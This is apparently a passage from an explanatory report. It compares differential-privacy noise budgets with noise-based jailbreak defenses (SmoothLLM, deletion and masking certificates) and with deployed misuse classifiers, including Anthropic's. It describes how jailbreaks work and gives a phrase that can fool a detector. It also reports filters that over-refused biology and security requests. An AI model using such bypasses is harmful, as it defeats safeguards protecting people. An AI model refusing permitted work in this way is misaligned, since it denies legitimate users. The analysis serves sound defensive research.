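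The limit is therefore 74%, which is a close approximation because the Bureau used a whole-number version of the bell curve. This protection is weak, since an attacker guessing at random would detect only 5%. The same formulas give Google's keyboard models mus between about 0.6 and 2 and limits of 16% to 64%, although their privacy unit is a device instead of a person.

Gomez and colleagues calculate a larger mu for the census, 2.702, which raises the limit to 85%. They used a budget that the Bureau released in August 2022, more than a year after it set the budget for the redistricting data. An earlier analysis of the same budget took more than nine hours on 96 processors, while their method took seconds on a laptop. Difficulty of calculation is therefore no longer a good reason to report only epsilon.

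The result can also be stated in the form that worked best in the survey about the manager. Suppose an attacker knows everything in the census except which of two equally likely versions of one person's record is correct. With μ at 2.29, the attacker can guess right at most 87 times out of 100, which is Φ(μ/2). Without the published data, the attacker would be right 50 times out of 100. Someone with no training can understand that comparison and see the risk, without concluding, as they might from 19.61, that the noise offers no protection.

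Even a well-explained total privacy budget doesn't show that some facts about a person are better protected than others. One expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* complained that institutions rarely discuss the smaller budgets within the total. For example, only the block level's rho of 0.10 applies to a move between blocks in the same block group. Mu is then about 0.45, and an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms can detect the move at most about 12% of the time, compared with 74% under the total budget.

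Invariants, the figures published without noise, narrow the guarantee. The limits of 74% and 87 out of 100 apply only when both versions of the census have the same invariants, including the state's population. If an attacker knows everyone else counted in a state, the published total reveals with certainty whether the census counted a particular person there. The noise still protects that person's race, age group and location within the state. An accurate statement of the guarantee would therefore give the mu, the privacy unit and the list of invariants.

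## Noise-based defenses for language models and their certificates

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as one to write a death threat, but an attacker can often get an answer by changing the wording. These attacks are called jailbreaks. Some append a string of meaningless characters that a program has found by trial and error. In others, a second language model rewrites the request until the first one answers it.

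Some designers apply randomized smoothing to the request, hoping the random alterations will disrupt the attack but leave the request readable. For text, the certified radius is the number of characters, words or tokens an attacker can change without affecting the decision.

### SmoothLLM's vote

Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM in 2023. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, credit it with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. It works in four steps:

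1. It copies the prompt N times and changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The language model answers every copy.
3. A separate check decides which answers are harmful.
4. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless answers.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) lists the default as ten copies with 10% of the characters changed.

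Suppose each copy defeats the attack with probability p, independently of the others. The defense works if at least half of the copies do so, which has the probability

Σ C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely, including when that outcome is a successful attack. With ten copies and p = 0.8, the defense works 99.4% of the time. With p = 0.4, it works only 37% of the time, so ten copies protect less well than one. The break-even point is about 0.42, which is below one half because a five-to-five tie counts as a success for the defense.

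The certificate therefore depends on p. Robey and colleagues assumed that changing enough characters in the attacker's string always disables it. Under that assumption, p is at least the chance that enough of the random changes land in the string. Suppose SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt in which the attacker's string occupies 100. On average, ten of the changes land in the string, and at least six do 97.8% of the time. If six changes always disabled the attack, p would be at least 0.978.

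### A certificate with a failure allowance

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption using 500 harmful prompts and two models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks became less successful as the number of changed characters grew, but their success rate never dropped to zero. For Llama 2, an appended string and randomly scattered changes, the success rate after j changes was roughly

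0.292 · e^(−0.376j) + 0.013.

The curve levels off at 1.3%, so some attacks survive any number of changes. When the changed characters were adjacent, the reported curve fell more slowly, and about 10% of attacks still succeeded after ten changes.

The 2025 certificate assumes that once the noise has changed enough characters, the attack succeeds with at most some small probability, rather than never. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call this probability ε, but "failure allowance" is a clearer name because the probability is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

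A designer first chooses the allowance, then uses the curve to find how many characters must be changed to meet it. For Llama 2, an allowance of 5% requires six changed characters. In the 240-character prompt, p is then at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. In one example, Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for an organization that wants to stop at least 95% of attacks. By the binomial formula, ten copies would stop 99.998% of attacks, but three would be enough, since they would stop 98.6%.

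These figures are probably too optimistic. The formula is valid only if the 5% holds for each attack string separately, but the curve gives an average over many strings. If 5% of strings survived every alteration and the rest survived none, the average would still be 5%, but no number of copies would stop more than 95% of the attacks.

The certificate also covers only attacks that behave like the ones used to produce the curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that requests rewritten in natural language still work after more changes than appended strings do, and they acknowledge that their curves may not hold for other attacks or models. They also assume that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to them. If someone developed an attack that survived the noise 60% of the time, p would be 0.4 and the vote would help the attacker. The certificate's arithmetic is sound, but it relies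 on data from past attacks, so its guarantee is closer to a forecast than a proof.

### Random deletion

A certificate that covers every possible attack must depend on something the attacker cannot influence. Random deletion provides this because a changed word cannot affect a copy that does not contain it.

Suppose a request has n tokens and the attacker has replaced r of them. For each copy, the defense keeps k tokens at random and hides the rest. There are C(n, k) equally likely choices of tokens to keep, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid all of the attacker's changes. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is therefore

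q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

If the request has 20 tokens and the defense keeps six, q is 0.70 for one changed token and 0.48 for two.

A copy without changed tokens is one that the defense could have made from the original request, so the model gives the same verdict on it. In the worst case, the attacker wins every other copy. If the model refused a share p of the copies before the attack, it still refuses at least p − (1 − q) of them afterward. A majority vote to refuse is safe if

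p − (1 − q) > 1/2.

In the example, suppose the model refused every copy of the original request. If one token is changed, it still refuses at least 70% of the copies, which is a majority. If two are changed, the guaranteed minimum is 48%, so the certified radius is one token.

This proof needs no assumption about the attack or the model, but the defense must hide more than half of the request to certify even one changed token by majority vote. This is because, for a single changed token, q is the share of tokens hidden.

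Long texts can tolerate word deletion better than short ones. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) used this in *AdaptDel*, which deletes a larger share of longer texts, to certify ordinary text classifiers that detect spam or sort reviews into five grades. With a minimum deletion rate of 90%, for example, the method keeps an average of 23 words from any long email. Its radius counts words the attacker inserts, removes or replaces.

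| Minimum share deleted | Spam: accuracy | Spam: average radius | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.2% | 0.5 words | 67.9% | 0.2 words |
| 80% | 98.0% | 3.2 | 63.1% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 97.7% | 6.3 | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 97.7% | 11.6 | 48.4% | 1.4 |

A handful of words is often enough to recognize spam, so the classifier loses almost no accuracy when words are deleted. But the grade of a review can depend on one or two words, which deletion can remove. Each certificate took 5,000 runs of the classifier, or about two to four seconds on one graphics processor. The classifier was a small model, and a large language model would take much longer.

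This defense is harder to apply to harmful requests because many are only a sentence long. Deleting 90% of the words in a six-word request for a death threat will usually leave one word or none.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply random deletion to harmful requests with a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method hides a random share of the user's tokens, leaves the application's own instructions intact, and then decides by vote whether to refuse. Cheng and colleagues also train the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to recognize harmful requests from fragments.

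When the defense kept 70% of the tokens, attacks with appended strings succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 84.2% against the undefended model. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens at this setting, which would be remarkably large for so little deletion.

The reported radius does not follow from the proof. If the defense keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. A model that complied whenever it saw that token would lose the vote by 70 to 30. Cheng and colleagues' proof accounts for this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by more than 2(1 − q). But their theorem and algorithm require a lead of only 1 − 2q, which is much easier to achieve.

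The table compares their median radii with the largest radius the proof allows, assuming that the model refuses every copy of the original request.

| Share of tokens kept | Radius the proof allows | Reported median radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 at most | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 8 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 |

The mistaken formula does not fully explain the results either. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each certificate, and with that many, the formula allows a certificate of at most seven tokens when the defense keeps 70% of the tokens. Huang and colleagues' results fit the stricter rule much better. Their average radius for spam is about half a word at 50% deletion.

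Other figures for the 70% setting are also hard to interpret. Accuracy on harmless questions is 94.1% in one table, close to the undefended model's 96.5%, but 67.9% in another. The paper reports a response time of 0.85 seconds without the defense and 1.95 seconds with it, though the latter presumably covers far fewer than 100,000 copies. The full set of certification experiments took about 450 GPU hours.

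The drop in successful attacks may still be real, since both the extra training and the vote could help. The drop is evidence about the three attack methods that Cheng and colleagues tried, but it does not support a certified radius of 14.6 tokens, and the paper's proof gives no certificate for this setting.

### Certifying a detector with a very low threshold

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify short requests with much less noise. They protect a detector, a language model instructed to label each request "safe" or "unsafe". Their system masks each token with a probability of 10%, or replaces it with a random one. Another model repairs the text before the detector reads it.

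With masking, a copy hides all of the attacker's changes only if every changed token is masked. The chance of this is 10% for one changed token, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. By the same worst-case argument as for deletion, an attacker who changes one token could win at least 90% of the copies, which is enough to defeat any majority vote.

Chen and colleagues therefore drop the majority rule. Their system blocks a request if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000. Suppose the detector flags 99.95% of the copies of an unaltered harmful request. If an attacker changes three tokens, the share guaranteed to be flagged falls to 99.95% − 99.9%, or 0.05%, which is still above the threshold, but there is no guarantee if the attacker changes four.

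On 50 harmful requests, random replacement gave an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens with GPT-4o as the detector, 1.54 with Llama 3 and 1.02 with Vicuna. The same method also gives SmoothLLM's character changes a certificate that needs no assumption about the attack. With GPT-4o, the average radius was 3.84 characters, far shorter than a 100-character attack string.

The threshold matters more than anything else. The table gives the average radius with masking across three detectors.

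| Share of copies the detector must flag | Average radius |
|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 tokens |
| 0.1% | 1.15 |
| 1% | 0.89 |
| 10% or 50% | 0 |

With masking, more noise reduced Llama 3's average radius from 1.82 tokens at 10% noise to 0.94 at 50% and 0.12 at 90%, because the masks hid more of the words that made the request harmful.

A certified radius of two tokens is small, but it is close to the most that a detector should average if it judges meaning correctly. Chen and colleagues went through the 50 requests and estimated that removing about three important tokens makes the average one harmless. A correct detector should then change its verdict, so its radius should average no more than 2.12. When GPT-4o repaired the masked text, the average radius rose above this limit to 2.76, apparently because GPT-4o had rebuilt harmful-looking requests from the context. A larger certified radius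 can therefore mean that the detector keeps blocking requests that are no longer harmful.

The bigger limitation is that the certificate covers replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones, and many attackers add text. Chen and colleagues partly address this by padding the request and adding noise to the padding too. With Llama 3 and 25% noise, they certify an average of 6.57 replaced tokens in the padded text. This average does not guarantee safety against any six appended tokens, and the attack strings in their tests were 20 tokens long.

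The certificates also require a lot of computation. Each one used a million noisy copies, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. A working system would not need to measure the radius of every request, but the low threshold would still require it to check many copies. After an attack within the certified radius, the detector might flag only one copy in 22,000, so the system would have to check about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag. With the ten copies that SmoothLLM uses, it would almost certainly miss the attack.

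Blocking a request after so few flags also means that even rare false alarms can block harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts. If the detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, its true false-alarm rate for that prompt is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence. They observed no false alarms, but they used the same prompts to set the threshold, so this does not show how often the detector would block other harmless requests. If it falsely flagged just one in a million copies, a system that checked 65,000 copies and acted on a single flag would still block a harmless request about 6% of the time. To keep false alarms rare, the detector is also instructed to label unclear requests as safe, which presumably makes it more likely to miss disguised requests.

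### Embedding noise

Hase and colleagues add noise after the model has converted the request's tokens to embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent them. Their defense makes ten copies of these embeddings and adds Gaussian noise to each. A vote across the copies chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the answer, and the model then continues that answer using the original request without noise. The defense relies on a model's tendency to keep refusing once it has started.

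The defense was tested on Vicuna with 13 billion parameters and compared with SmoothLLM. AlpacaEval measures how often another language model prefers Vicuna's answers over reference answers, and IFEval measures how often Vicuna follows instructions such as a word limit. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | Successful attacks: appended string | Successful attacks: rewritten request | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
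|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM, 10% of characters | 7 | 66 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| Embedding noise, σ = 0.4 | – | 50 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| Embedding noise, σ = 0.8 | 9 | – | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Embedding noise, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 30 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

At σ = 1.0, embedding noise stops more attacks than SmoothLLM and does less damage to ordinary answers. It also takes less computation. For a 200-token answer, SmoothLLM generates ten full answers, or 2,000 tokens. The embedding defense generates ten versions of the first 20 tokens and one version of the other 180, or 380 tokens. Both defenses also process the prompt ten times.

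These values of σ apply only to the type of noise in the table, which changes the length of each embedding but not its direction. When Hase and colleagues used ordinary Gaussian noise, which pushes embeddings in all directions, a σ of 0.04 was enough to stop nearly all attacks with appended strings. A noise level is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer also states the type of noise.

Neither version has a certificate. Randomized smoothing works for images because the noise makes the original and altered inputs hard to tell apart. Noise that only stretches or shrinks an embedding leaves two tokens distinguishable at any σ if their embeddings point in different directions, so a worst-case proof of this kind cannot cover even one replaced token. Ordinary Gaussian noise could in principle support a proof, but σ would have to be large enough to blur the differences between tokens, which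 might also make the request unreadable.

The evidence for embedding noise comes entirely from attack tests. Hase and colleagues used ready-made attack prompts, so an attacker who prepared for the noise might do better. Chen and colleagues' results may also overstate the protection that randomness gives. Their strongest attack defeated nearly every defense without randomness, but models with randomized defenses still refused 62% to 88% of the time. They suspect that the randomness disrupted the search for an attack string, and that the search missed many strings that would have worked. They point out that adding a plain sentence such as "do not answer this question" to a harmful request can make the detector classify it as safe.

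### When noise weakens refusals

Noise can also make a model more likely to answer a harmful request. Chen and colleagues tested one attack that relies on a long, natural-looking prompt instead of a string that stops working when slightly changed. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | No defense | Random replacement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 16% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 73% | 69% |

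Both kinds of noise made both models less safe against this attack, probably because a long prompt still works after losing some words, while the model may no longer recognize the harmful request inside it. A vote could make this worse. If the model had a 16% chance of refusing each noisy copy of every request, a vote among ten copies would reduce the refusal rate to about 1%.

Noise inside the model can have a similar effect. In the 2025 paper Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails, Prithviraj Singh Shahani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to several openly available models' activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. The noise increased the rate of harmful output by up to 27%, and models with more thorough safety training were no better protected.

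This does not contradict Hase and colleagues' results. An attack string often depends on an exact sequence of characters, so a little noise can break it without doing much harm to the model's judgment. A harmful request in plain language has no such sequence, so noise can only interfere with the refusal. Attack tests alone can miss this problem. A designer should also measure how often the model refuses noisy copies of undisguised harmful requests, because a vote will help only if the model already refuses most of those copies.

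## Filters in deployed language models: thresholds and false refusals

Companies that offer language models to the public block harmful requests mainly with trained classifiers, which score each conversation for danger. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply or hands the request to a weaker model. The companies pay people to attack these filters and report the results, but the filters have no formal guarantees of robustness.

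There is no public evidence that any major provider uses randomized smoothing against harmful requests. Anthropic withholds some details of its classifiers for security reasons, so outsiders can't rule it out completely. The computation it requires is a likely reason to avoid it. The certified detector that Chen and colleagues built would have to check about 65,000 noisy copies of a request, while an ordinary classifier processes the request once.

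### What a threshold trades

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. The table shows three thresholds for an imaginary classifier.

| Score needed to block | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Medium | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

At the medium setting, the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks only one harmless request in 1,000. Even so, about ten of every eleven requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests it blocks, then the harmful share of blocked requests is

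πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Moving from the medium to the low setting catches four more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 2,250 for each extra catch. The low setting is better if one missed harmful request does more damage than 2,250 false refusals. That may well be true when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but hardly when it is for an insulting joke. Someone at the company has to make that judgment, because measuring the classifier's accuracy doesn't settle it. Retraining the classifier, unlike moving the threshold, can catch more harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones at the same time.

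### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first published design. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution. For example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic trains two classifiers on sample conversations that a language model writes from the list. One checks the request. As the model writes its reply, the other estimates at every token whether the whole reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as that estimate passes the threshold.

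Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

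Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The paper's summary gives the 0.38% close to the 3,000 hours of human attacks, but those attacks were on the stricter prototype. The attackers' failure is therefore weak evidence of how well the version with few false refusals resists attack.

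The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a simple formula, reads the protected model's internal activations while the model writes. It averages its recent scores so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply.
2. If the average is high enough, a separate language model judges the request and reply together. The final score combines its verdict with the probe's.

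A false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check, so Anthropic can set that threshold low. The first-stage probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It also takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

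The researchers tested four designs. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
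| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic considers the last design ready for production. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. The refusal rate comes from running the filter in the background on real traffic for a month, starting on December 1, 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a more than sevenfold drop. Most of that drop must have come from something other than the design, perhaps the training data or the choice of threshold, because their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The reduction in compute is much more impressive. If the old design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

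The evidence on security is also weaker than the table suggests. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the new design. At the old design's rate of 13 in 695,000, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new design is probably more secure, but one discovery is too few to show by how much. Expert attackers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though with considerable effort.

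For most of these tests, Anthropic first chose the rate of false refusals it would accept. It set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the classifier resisted attacks. The Census Bureau's committee had likewise put accuracy first when it set its privacy budget.

A filter that refuses 0.05% of all requests can wrongly refuse at most 0.05% of them, but the share wrongly refused can be much higher within a particular group. If one request in 1,000 concerned advanced biology, the filter could refuse half of those requests and still refuse only 0.05% of the total.

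OpenAI has a similar two-tier filter. Its first tier decides only whether a conversation is about biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who give no refusal rate or cost for it. Without a refusal rate, we can't tell which company's filter refuses biologists less often.

### The complaints about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with much broader filters than these. When the classifiers linked a request to hacking, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, the request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

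Security specialists objected at once. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, told SC Media, "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." She said that even reading a blog post could trigger the filter. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, found that a request to "write secure code" also triggered it. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* describes a researcher who triggered it by asking for a code review. Someone at an AI security start-up defended the caution, arguing that a company should block too much at launch and relax the limits later. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a similar backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of scientific questions.

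These accounts are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Anthropic's own figure. The 5% covers all customers together, so a security team may trigger the filter all day even if a customer who writes marketing copy never does. Census users had a similar complaint when the data for their small towns had large errors despite a good national average.

The figure also counts sessions instead of requests, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%. Refusal rates, like privacy budgets, need a stated unit. If a session had 50 requests and each had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the filter, about 5% of sessions would include at least one fallback. Real fallbacks surely cluster in some sessions, which makes the conversion even less certain.

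Some of Fable 5's other safeguards gave users no sign that they had acted. Anthropic apologized within days and made them visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that using invisible safeguards had been "the wrong tradeoff". That seems right, because a user who doesn't know that a filter has changed the answer can't complain or take the question elsewhere, so few complaints would be poor evidence of few errors.

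### Retuning the filters

A jailbreak of Fable 5 soon prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for a time. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This figure is a test result for one known technique and provides no formal guarantee.

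Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely. It aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Before the launch, an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

In July, Anthropic explained that its system allows, monitors or blocks each security request, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Monitoring is useful for doubtful cases, because the user then loses only some privacy if the alarm is false. The classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives.

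Biology had the widest margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It had judged that misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would delay the model by weeks or months for everyone else. Afterward, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

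Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now usually reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still don't, so the model remains unsuitable for professional drug development. The 85% counts all biology fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. Anthropic says the new filter still "generally" catches dangerous requests but doesn't say how many it misses. Without that number, an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from a better classifier and how much from a looser one.

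A less capable model needs less filtering. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 reroutes security requests less often than Fable 5 does, and that it reroutes no biology requests because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

### Access for verified users

Providers also let some customers avoid the filters. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept their information secure. It now has a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists several models for which security teams can apply. OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber.

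The most capable models come in two versions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but only approved customers can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow security and biology work.

The base-rate formula supports using weaker filters for vetted users. Suppose vetting lowers the harmful share of requests from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The medium threshold from the earlier example would then block about 1,050 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught, up from about ten. A threshold that is reasonable for the public would be far too strict for this group. But the argument depends on the quality of the vetting, since a dangerous applicant who gets through will also face weaker filters.

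Verification helps institutions more than individuals. An independent security researcher may find it hard to prove "organizational legitimacy", and a student with one blocked question is unlikely to apply. An appeal, in which a person reviews a particular refusal, would suit them better. It is unconfirmed whether any large provider offers appeals for these filters.

### Waiting for better filters

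By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a November 30 essay that described the company's costly delays. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage on these filters in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

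This differs from the choice Anthropic made in June, when it released Fable 5 quickly and accepted many false refusals. A company can always lower the threshold further, but if the filter blocks most of what a new model does best, there is little reason to release the model. Amodei's statement includes no numerical standard for missed harm or false refusals, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the classifiers have met the standard when releases resume.

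### Random padding in streamed replies

Some providers do add random noise, but for the narrower purpose of hiding a conversation's subject from eavesdroppers. A chatbot's reply usually reaches the user in small encrypted pieces. An eavesdropper on the network can't read them but can see their size and timing, which may be enough to guess the subject. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study of this kind of eavesdropping, OpenAI and Microsoft attach random text to the pieces to disguise their size.

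The padding helped only a little in the study's tests. For Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, it lowered the eavesdropper's average precision from 97.5% to 92.9%. Precision is the share of the eavesdropper's alarms that are correct, averaged here over thresholds from strict to loose. Sending fake pieces at random moments helped about as much for OpenAI's version, lowering average precision from 98.1% to 93.3%. GPT-4o mini was especially vulnerable, and the defenses worked poorly on it.

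Composition explains part of the difficulty. Suppose pieces of a reply about a sensitive subject are half a character longer on average, and the padding varies with a standard deviation of 10 characters. The noise hides the difference in any single piece. But over a reply of 200 pieces, the noise in the average length shrinks to about 0.7 characters. Dividing the half-character difference by that noise gives a mu of about 0.7. An eavesdropper who accepts a 5% false alarm rate could recognize the subject about 17% of the time from average length alone. After ten such replies, mu is about 2.2 and the detection rate is 72%.

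OpenAI and Microsoft could publish a calculation like this for their own padding and state how many replies the padding is meant to protect. Neither company appears to have publicly justified the amount it uses. Heavier padding would use more bandwidth, which *Whisper Leak* describes as less of a constraint for providers than delay or computing power. But padding disguises only the size of the pieces, so even a very large amount would leave their timing exposed.

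## What the cases share and where the comparison with language models fails

Nearly every institution in the privacy cases chose its own level of protection. The table compares seven cases, two of which have no privacy-loss budget.

| Case | Who set the level | Privacy unit | Did data users see results first? | What the institution disclosed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census redistricting data | A Bureau committee | One person's record | Yes, on 2010 data | Epsilon, rho, code and settings | Two failed lawsuits, then a ban on noise |
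| Apple, 2016 | Apple | One submission | Apple was the only user | No epsilon at first | Outsiders worked out the settings; collection continued |
| VaultGemma | Google | 1,024 tokens of text | No | Epsilon, delta and unit | A public model about five years behind others |
| Facebook links | Facebook | One action | No | Epsilon, delta and noise size | Researchers could correct for the noise but not for missing users |
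| Israeli births | The ministry, with data users | One birth | They agreed on accuracy criteria first | Epsilon and method | Publication |
| Google Search, 2026 | European Commission | None | Rivals commented on a draft | The filtering rules | Google appealed |
| Clio | Anthropic | None | Anthropic was the only user at first | Design and test results | Researchers extracted private details from a copy |

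The Census Bureau disclosed the most and still lost the use of noise, while Apple disclosed very little and kept collecting data. The difference probably comes from whom the errors affect. Only Apple reads its noisy emoji counts, but planners and mapmakers across the country depend on the census. Language model filters resemble the census in this respect, because false refusals affect people with harmless requests, who notice them. This does not justify secrecy, because Apple's lack of disclosure hid settings that gave no meaningful guarantee over a year.

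### Budgets that follow from accuracy

Early advice was to set epsilon at 0.01 or 0.1, or at most about 1.1. The census ended at 19.61 and the Israeli birth data at 9.98, in both cases because the institution first decided how accurate the data had to be. The customary limit of 10 for machine learning also reflects what developers could achieve. Facebook, by contrast, stayed within the early advice with an epsilon of 0.45 for each kind of action, and its researchers received view counts that were often off by thousands.

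Desfontaines records much larger values in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. By his conversion, the settings Apple later documented allow a daily epsilon of 16 for new words alone, and 54 if a device used every feature he lists. Apple also mixes reports from many devices, which presumably strengthens the protection. Google used an epsilon "in the hundreds" to train a model for selecting text on Android phones. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) finds that epsilons range more widely in industry than in research, and that companies disclose too little about them. OpenDP points out that institutions have few guidelines for choosing an epsilon, and that the right choice depends on the context.

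These values don't rank the systems, because the privacy units differ. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) argues that what a budget covers matters more than its exact size. Researchers who compete for a small epsilon can get one by protecting less, for example by protecting only the income that a model learns to predict and not the personal details it uses to predict it. A designer who wants to report a large certified radius might similarly be tempted to count edits to meaningless padding.

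### Can a large budget protect anyone?

Desfontaines calculates in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that, taken literally, a guarantee of ε = 7 means an attacker who is 10% sure of something about a person could become more than 99% sure. He still thinks such a large budget can be worth having, and uses imaginary hospital records to explain why. Their owner wants to publish a model that predicts how long patients will stay, but the model is useful only at ε = 42.

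The owner should first check the accounting. The epsilon of 42 is an upper limit, and a better proof might lower it to 21 without any change to the noise, just as a new proof halved the rho of one census file. The owner can then work out what the 21 covers. It applies to patients with several visits, while a single visit might have an epsilon of 7 and a single diagnosis 2. Three quarters of patients might have only one visit. At ε = 2, an attacker who is 10% sure of a diagnosis could become at most 45% sure. Finally, experts can attack the model. If they fail, an easy attack is less likely to exist, though the model could still be unsafe.

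If the budget still looks high, Desfontaines asks what the owner would do instead. Organizations rarely keep such data to themselves. They usually fall back on an informal method such as k-anonymity, which puts no limit on privacy loss. Abowd, whom he quotes, describes the first step away from those methods as going "from infinite to bounded privacy loss".

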